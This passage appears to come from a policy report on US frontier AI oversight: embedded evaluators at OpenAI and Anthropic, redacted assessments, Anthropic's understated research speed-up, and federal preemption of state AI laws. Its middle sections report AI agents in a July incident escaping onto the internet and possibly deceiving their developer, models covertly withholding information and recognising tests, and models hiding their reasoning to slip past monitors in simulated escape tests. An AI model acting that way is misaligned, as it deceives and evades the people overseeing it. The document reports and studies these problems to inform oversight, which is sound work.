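The rules on publication have improved since the summer. Between July 21 and August 11, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Apollo and Transluce can now say when a redaction affected their conclusions. But Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which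 are the models the letter's signers most wanted scrutinized. At Anthropic, METR may describe each type of redaction and say whether it thinks the redaction was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators with less access, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, still need Anthropic's permission to publish.

None of the published terms appears to require a developer to fix what an evaluator finds. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but neither group had verified the repairs. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can ask difficult questions but belongs to the organization being evaluated.

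### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On November 5 METR published the most revealing outside study of an AI company so far. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, because a large speed-up could produce dangerous capabilities before anyone had prepared for them. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the study from August 12 to October 29 and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and forecasts for future models.

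Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate draws on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. Since October 2025, the company's scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9.

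METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. It found no bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but admits that its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. An evaluator with less time or access might have settled on one of the earlier views.

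The public cannot check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could state its main conclusions freely and list the important evidence it could not discuss. It acknowledges that readers must rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

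Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers move faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by its co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give rivals a "roadmap". The argument has merit, since anyone worried about the pace of AI should not want those methods to spread. But McCandlish also called the information commercially sensitive, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Outsiders cannot tell which passages Anthropic removed for safety and which for profit.

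The assessment began before Anthropic's October agreement with METR and was separate from it. The agreement limits redactions to areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. It is unclear whether these limits would have kept more of the evidence in the assessment.

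METR's second finding that day was that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In that report, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up was considerable, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two and thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but also called it "plausible" that the speed-up exceeded two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

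Anthropic gave the public a firm "not yet", which was not false, since 1.97 is less than two, but left out the private report's admission that the speed-up might already have passed two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed low catastrophic risks, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. On November 10, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed.

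This was METR's second such criticism. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. Both reviews are good evidence for the signers' second demand, because only someone with access to the private material could have seen how the August report softened it. They are also evidence that a voluntary arrangement can embarrass the company that agreed to it.

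### What a legal mandate would have changed

A mandate would have changed coverage the most. Nobody has published a comparable assessment of OpenAI, Google or Meta, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic is unusually fast or just unusually open. METR wanted to survey misalignment at OpenAI broadly but got to examine only one training run. A mandate would also have removed a disadvantage of being open, since Anthropic got several days of bad headlines that its rivals avoided by not inviting anyone to measure the same thing.

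A law could have made the correction quicker. Anthropic's wording stood from August until November, but an evaluator with a legal right to review the report before publication could have objected at once. Anthropic also decided for itself whether it had crossed a threshold. If it and the evaluator still disagreed about that, the law could have required a public explanation or left the decision to a regulator.

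Redactions might leave the public with less information than the signers hope. They want evaluations to be "transparent", but no sensible law would force a developer to publish how it speeds up AI research. Congress could instead require that an agency receive the full text and approve each redaction. The verifiers' reports to the Commerce Department under the Frontier Act might allow this. The agency would then be a second informed reader of METR's conclusions, but it would answer to the president.

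A mandate might also have made the evaluation worse in one respect, by making Anthropic less open. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues. A statute can compel documents and interviews, but a company facing fines will send its lawyers to the interviews and may provide only what the law requires. Congress could reduce this risk by protecting employees who speak to an evaluator and by leaving companies free to offer more.

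Three state laws go some way toward a mandate. The Illinois law, which the governor signed in July, is the first in the country to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). But Anthropic finished three internal models in about four months, so an annual audit focused on a particular model could describe one the company no longer uses. The audits will be more useful if they examine how a developer tests and monitors whatever models it is running.

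California has legislated on the evaluators themselves, with SB 813 on certifying them and AB 1405 on registering auditors. Certification requires someone to judge whether an evaluator is competent, while registration mainly lets the public see who is doing the work and makes it easier to trace a bad audit to its author. Both could also help other states, such as Illinois, which will need qualified auditors by 2028. However, neither gives an auditor access to a developer unless the law also requires the developer to grant it.

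### What evaluators cannot yet measure

Even an evaluator with complete access would face a model that may know it is being tested. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (September 2025) described an experiment with Apollo on covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. Extra training cut the rate of such actions in the o3 model from 13 to 0.4 percent. But OpenAI warned that the improvement might partly reflect the models' growing ability to recognize tests, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure.

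Evaluators have partly made up for this by reading the reasoning that models write out as they work. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that this method is becoming less useful. Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In simulated escape tests, recent models were also more likely to get past a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading visible reasoning.

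These findings weaken some parts of an evaluation more than others. Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's training rewarded subversion, whether demanding tests provoke it, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The British results are most relevant to the last question. They affect training records and logs of real use less, because that evidence does not depend on a model failing to recognize an artificial test, though a capable model might conceal its conduct there too. As tests become less reliable, evaluators will need more of the internal access that OpenAI has been slowest to give.

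The volume of records also makes independent evaluation difficult. METR's investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the July attack and admitted that the agents' judgment was much worse than human researchers', according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They could still reconstruct a single attack, but an auditor would find it much harder to certify that nothing else had gone wrong.

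### Scarce auditors, trade secrets and false comfort

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared METR's six-person team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but Krell replies that banks get bigger teams and decades of established procedure. He is right that six people will leave much unread. The shortage also goes beyond the size of this team, because METR, a small nonprofit, is working at both Anthropic and OpenAI and helped investigate the July attack. If METR has a blind spot, several companies' evaluations may share it.

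Money can help with this. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. A legal requirement would give other firms a reason to hire and train people, as securities law did for accountants, and the laws proposed so far would cover only a few developers at first. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which supports mandatory audits, also accepts that the profession has to grow. Its January 2026 paper *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Congress could require a lower level now and a higher one once enough auditors could provide it. The danger is that the lower level becomes permanent because the companies find it comfortable.

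Developers reasonably worry that embedded evaluators could leak their secrets, since an evaluator who works at two rivals learns things about each that the other would pay to know. METR had two security incidents this year, although it believes nobody accessed sensitive information. But the same companies already trust thousands of employees who may leave for a competitor. During the summer pilot at OpenAI, the evaluators used company devices that never left the building. A law could also require a waiting period before an evaluator joins a rival and penalize leaks, which would protect secrets without letting the developer decide what the evaluator concludes.

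People may mistake an evaluation for a guarantee, which is the hardest objection to answer. A developer could truthfully advertise that METR judged the catastrophic risks from its July models to be low, without mentioning the crossed threshold or the missing evidence. Transluce warns that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of transparency and oversight, and plans to list what it requested and what OpenAI refused. AVERI's levels would also help, because they would show how deeply the auditor had looked. Congress could require both the list and the levels, and could bar developers from citing an audit in their marketing unless they also published the auditor's statement of what the audit had left out.

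## Whether states may go further than Congress

Illinois has the only American law that requires annual audits of frontier developers, and Congress could void it with a single sentence in a federal law. The letter's signers want to prevent that by making the federal rules a floor, so that developers would have to obey both the federal law and any stricter state law. Much of the technology industry instead wants a single rule for all fifty states.

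### The laws at stake

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. New York's RAISE Act, which Bores sponsored, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and uses the same revenue threshold, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 has similar reporting and transparency rules that also start that month, and its audits begin a year later.

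The Frontier Act, the bipartisan House bill, would replace much of this. The version introduced in July compares with the two older state laws as follows.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Frontier Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Up to 180 days after passage for incident reports; a year for frameworks |
| Size of company that owes the main duties | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
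| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation for each day |

By these measures the Frontier Act is at least as strict as either state law, and it covers companies with big budgets and modest sales that the state laws would not. It also covers a loss of control that harms nobody, whereas SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires companies to report one only if it causes death or injury. July's attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report it to California unless its agents had also deceived the company in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

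A ceiling can therefore raise standards on the day it takes effect. The public is worse off if Congress sets the ceiling low, or sets it well but doesn't update it as the technology changes.

### One incident, three deadlines

Suppose Congress gives developers 30 days to report an incident, as Warner's September bill does for ordinary incidents. Suppose also that a developer discovers on March 1, 2027, that its agents have caused an incident serious enough to fall under every law.

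If the federal law is a floor, the developer must tell New York by March 4, California by March 16 and the federal government by March 31. It would probably write one report in the first three days and send it to all three governments. If the federal law is a ceiling, the developer must file only the federal report, by March 31. New York could not fine it for waiting until then, and state officials would hear about the incident earlier only if somebody chose to tell them.

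The extra 27 days could matter a great deal. If OpenAI's June 27 security alert had started a reporting clock, a 72-hour deadline would have left more than a week to intervene before the agents got back onto the internet on July 8. A 15-day deadline would have expired on July 12, too late to prevent that, and a 30-day deadline on July 27, six days after OpenAI had made the incident public.

Early reports are often incomplete, as OpenAI's first public statement was. The Frontier Act sensibly lets developers amend their reports. Warner's bill would also require some reports within 72 hours, so the gap might disappear for the worst incidents, depending on which incidents that deadline covers.

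### From a ten-year ban to a narrower ceiling

Proposals to override state AI laws have become narrower each time Congress has considered them. The broadest was Section 43201(c) of the 2025 budget bill, which would have stopped states and cities from regulating AI models and systems for a decade. The Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls the vote a clear rejection but argues that the pressure to centralize authority over AI persists.

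Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on December 11, 2025, created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge those laws. It also denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework and directed White House officials to draft recommendations for Congress, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

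No court had ruled on these theories by the end of November, but pressure can lead a state to change its law without a ruling. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's law, and the state replaced it in May, before any judge decided the cases. EPIC complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado's legislators may have replaced the law because of their own doubts about it rather than the lawsuits.

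The link is clearer in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a frontier AI bill that would have required published safety plans, whistleblower protection and incident reports within 15 days. In February the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a state House committee without dissent, but it failed in the state senate. In June Fiefia won 69.5 percent of the vote in a primary against a sitting Republican state senator, so defying the White House on AI evidently did him little harm.

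That month Congress returned to the subject with the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but left states free to regulate models once they were in use. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026) says the sponsors wanted to "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois laws, and that state attorneys general would still enforce the federal versions. It also lists state laws the bill would override outright, including California's AB 2013, on the disclosure of training data.

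DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) points out that the draft borrowed heavily from the state laws. But two of its three main sections on frontier developers would have expired after three years. If Congress had not acted by then, the federal duties and the ban on state duties would have lapsed together.

A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states objected on June 16 that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". Charlie Bullock of LawAI otherwise admired the draft, but judged in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) that its preemption would make it do more harm than good. The groups that Demand Progress had convened saw no need to accept preemption in exchange for the worthwhile parts. They said in their June letter that Congress could pass those parts "on their own merits, whenever it likes".

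### Section 9(b) of the Frontier Act

When Obernolte and Trahan introduced the Frontier Act in July, they confined preemption to catastrophic risk. Under Section 9(b), no state could "adopt or enforce" a requirement that places "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Those areas cover most of what the three state laws do.

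Under the bill, states could still enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers, so lawsuits like Florida's, which is based on public nuisance and consumer protection, could probably continue. States could also protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and set rules for their own purchases. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, because they fall outside the bill's three areas. Representative Trahan's office says Public Knowledge backed the bill because of the narrower clause. Public Knowledge also signed the September letter, so at least one signer had been willing to support a bill that stops states from going further in some areas.

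State attorneys general who asked to receive the federal incident reports could also sue developers for federal penalties. But they could not sue over a violation while the US attorney general had a case pending about it, and a later federal case would put theirs on hold. States could therefore act if the federal government ignored a violation, but even a half-hearted federal case would block them.

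The clause also leaves a gap that its sponsors may not have intended. The federal duties apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the ban on state rules protects any company that builds, trains or owns an AI model, according to the U.S. House of Representatives text. A developer that built a dangerous model just below the threshold would have no duties under the act, and no state could require it to report an incident. Because the Commerce Department could not lower the threshold, the gap could grow.

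It is also unclear what makes an obligation "new". A company would argue that the word covers anything the federal act does not require. California could reply that SB 53 is not new because it predates the act. The phrase "adopt or enforce" favors the company, because a state can enforce only laws it has already adopted. The sponsors could have avoided the argument by naming the laws they meant to displace.

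Preemption would also leave a gap before the federal rules begin. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that it would take effect immediately, while the market for licensed verifiers "will take years to set up". The gap would affect simpler duties too. If the act passed on March 1, 2027, the Commerce Department would have until late August to create a channel for incident reports, and developers would have until March 2028 to publish frameworks. SB 53 would already be unenforceable in those areas, so for some months developers might not have to report an incident like July's to anyone. Congress could close the gap by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement begins.

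The three-year limit that people sometimes attribute to the Frontier Act comes from the June draft. Section 9 of the act has no end date, so its preemption is narrower than the draft's but could last much longer.

### Trahan's floor

On November 19, two weeks after the Democrats won the House, Trahan released an outline that turns Section 9(b) into what she calls "floor preemption", under which the federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that her new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. She may go ahead without Obernolte.

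According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan had not published the full text by November 29. In her outline, she accepts the letter's third demand in principle, but the effect of a preemption clause depends on its exact words, as the problem with the word "new" shows.

She has an important ally in Ted Lieu, who wrote the Kill Switch Act and will be the fourth-ranking House Democrat in January. He would reject a bill that barred states from exceeding federal standards, and he is drafting an AI testing and disclosure bill that would set a federal minimum, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu does not oppose all preemption, and in December 2025 he said that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress had set a "reasonable standard". A bill that set only a minimum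 could pass the House without Republican votes, but it would still need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who has spent a year fighting state AI laws.

### The case for a single rule

Supporters of preemption argue that AI is a national business with national risks. In a June opinion article in Bloomberg Government, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan wrote that the dangers "don't stop at state lines". They are obviously right, since OpenAI's agents could have attacked a company in any state from a test run in any other. This is a good argument for a federal law, but it doesn't by itself show that states should not add to that law.

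One argument against letting states go further is that the strictest state would set the rule for the whole country, although most Americans cannot vote for its legislators. A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so it is unlikely to keep one safety framework for New Yorkers and a laxer one for Texans. If the strictest state made a mistake, such as forcing developers to publish test results that help criminals, the whole country would suffer the consequences, and a federal floor would not prevent this.

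Supporters of preemption also cite the cost of complying with many laws. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a coalition letter to Congress in January, warned that regulatory fragmentation threatened national security and asked Congress to preempt certain state AI laws for a limited period "while a durable national framework is developed". The Cato Institute argued in October that a federal framework would benefit consumers and industry only if it replaced the patchwork of state laws, which the institute called "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

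The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is almost no help in working out what a few large developers would save if New York could not ask them for a report.

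The signers distrust this case because the January letter asks Congress to suspend state laws first and write the national framework later. They can point out that three states have passed frontier safety laws while Congress has passed none. If Congress suspended state laws and then stalled as it did this autumn, the country would have neither state nor federal rules. Even a temporary ban on state laws could outlast several generations of models. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said at a debate on December 1, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

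Fiefia conceded part of the case for preemption. He said the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states should keep authority over matters such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. The Frontier Act as introduced divides responsibility similarly, but the signers ask for more than this.

### Whether state rules conflict

Two laws conflict in the strict sense when nobody can obey both. This would happen if one state required a developer to publish something that another required it to keep secret. Different deadlines do not create such a conflict, because a company that reports within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline. Different fines do not create one either.

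State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to CCIA. Those bills cover the whole field of AI. Only three states have comprehensive frontier safety laws, and those laws resemble one another. Fiefia's failed bill in Utah used the same computing threshold as California's law, the same $500 million revenue threshold for its heaviest duties and the same 15-day deadline. States seem to be copying each other, much as OpenAI hoped they would when it promoted reverse federalism.

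CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave a better example at the December debate. He said some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the collection or storage of the personal information that could prove them. This may well be a real conflict, but it does not concern frontier safety, and the Frontier Act would not resolve it because it lets states set age verification rules. Schruers also worried that states would define AI products differently and that small businesses would suffer most. Definitions could diverge as more states legislate, but the main duties in the frontier laws do not apply to companies that earn less than $500 million a year, which excludes small businesses.

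The evidence is still thin because California's is the only one of the three laws in force until January, so no developer has yet had to comply with all three. A company that reports one incident to three states may have to give each one different details, and its engineers would have to answer three sets of questions while trying to contain the damage. More laws are also likely. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, and Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress. So far, though, the burden looks like extra paperwork for some of the world's richest companies, and supporters of preemption have not identified a state rule on frontier AI that forces a developer to break another state's law.

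### Who decides what is "more protective"

Under Trahan's floor, somebody would have to compare state laws with the federal one, which could be hard. For example, Congress might require developers to report any loss of control within 30 days, while a state requires a report within 72 hours but only if somebody is hurt. Either law could count as more protective overall, because the state's is faster but the federal one covers more incidents. If the laws were instead compared provision by provision, the state's deadline might still apply when somebody is hurt, and the federal rule would cover everything else. That is workable, but companies would have to track parts of many laws.

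The two sides would sometimes disagree about what protection means. A state might require developers to publish more about how they test their models. A developer could make the self-serving but not absurd argument that this makes the public less safe, because hackers would read the disclosures too.

If the act named nobody to settle such disputes, judges would settle them one lawsuit at a time. Courts in different parts of the country could reach different answers, so the rules could still vary from place to place. States could not count on the traditional presumption that Congress does not mean to displace state law unless it makes that purpose clear. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that this presumption no longer applies when a statute contains an explicit preemption clause, according to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress.

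An agency could decide faster and more consistently. The obvious candidate is the Commerce Department, which would run the rest of the Frontier Act. But the department answers to a president whose task force exists to challenge state AI laws, and whose staff called Utah's bill unfixable. A later president might make the opposite mistake and approve every state rule, however clumsy. If Congress chooses an agency, it should at least keep any state law that the agency rejects in force until a court has reviewed the decision.

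Congress could also avoid most of these comparisons. Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, suggested at the December debate that federal lawmakers match the strongest state protections and leave direct clashes to ordinary conflict preemption. Under that doctrine, federal law generally overrides a state law only if a company cannot obey both or if the state law obstructs Congress's purpose. Judges would still have to interpret that purpose, but they would not have to rank every state law by how much it protects people.

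This approach would leave weaker state laws in place alongside the federal one. Trahan presumably wants to remove them to spare companies the duplication, but Congress could reduce duplication without removing them. SB 53 already lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, provided the federal rule is stricter or substantially equivalent. Congress could encourage other states to do the same and have the Commerce Department forward each report to them. A state official would still decide whether the federal rule was good enough, which developers may dislike, but if the official decided it wasn't, a developer would only have to file a second report.
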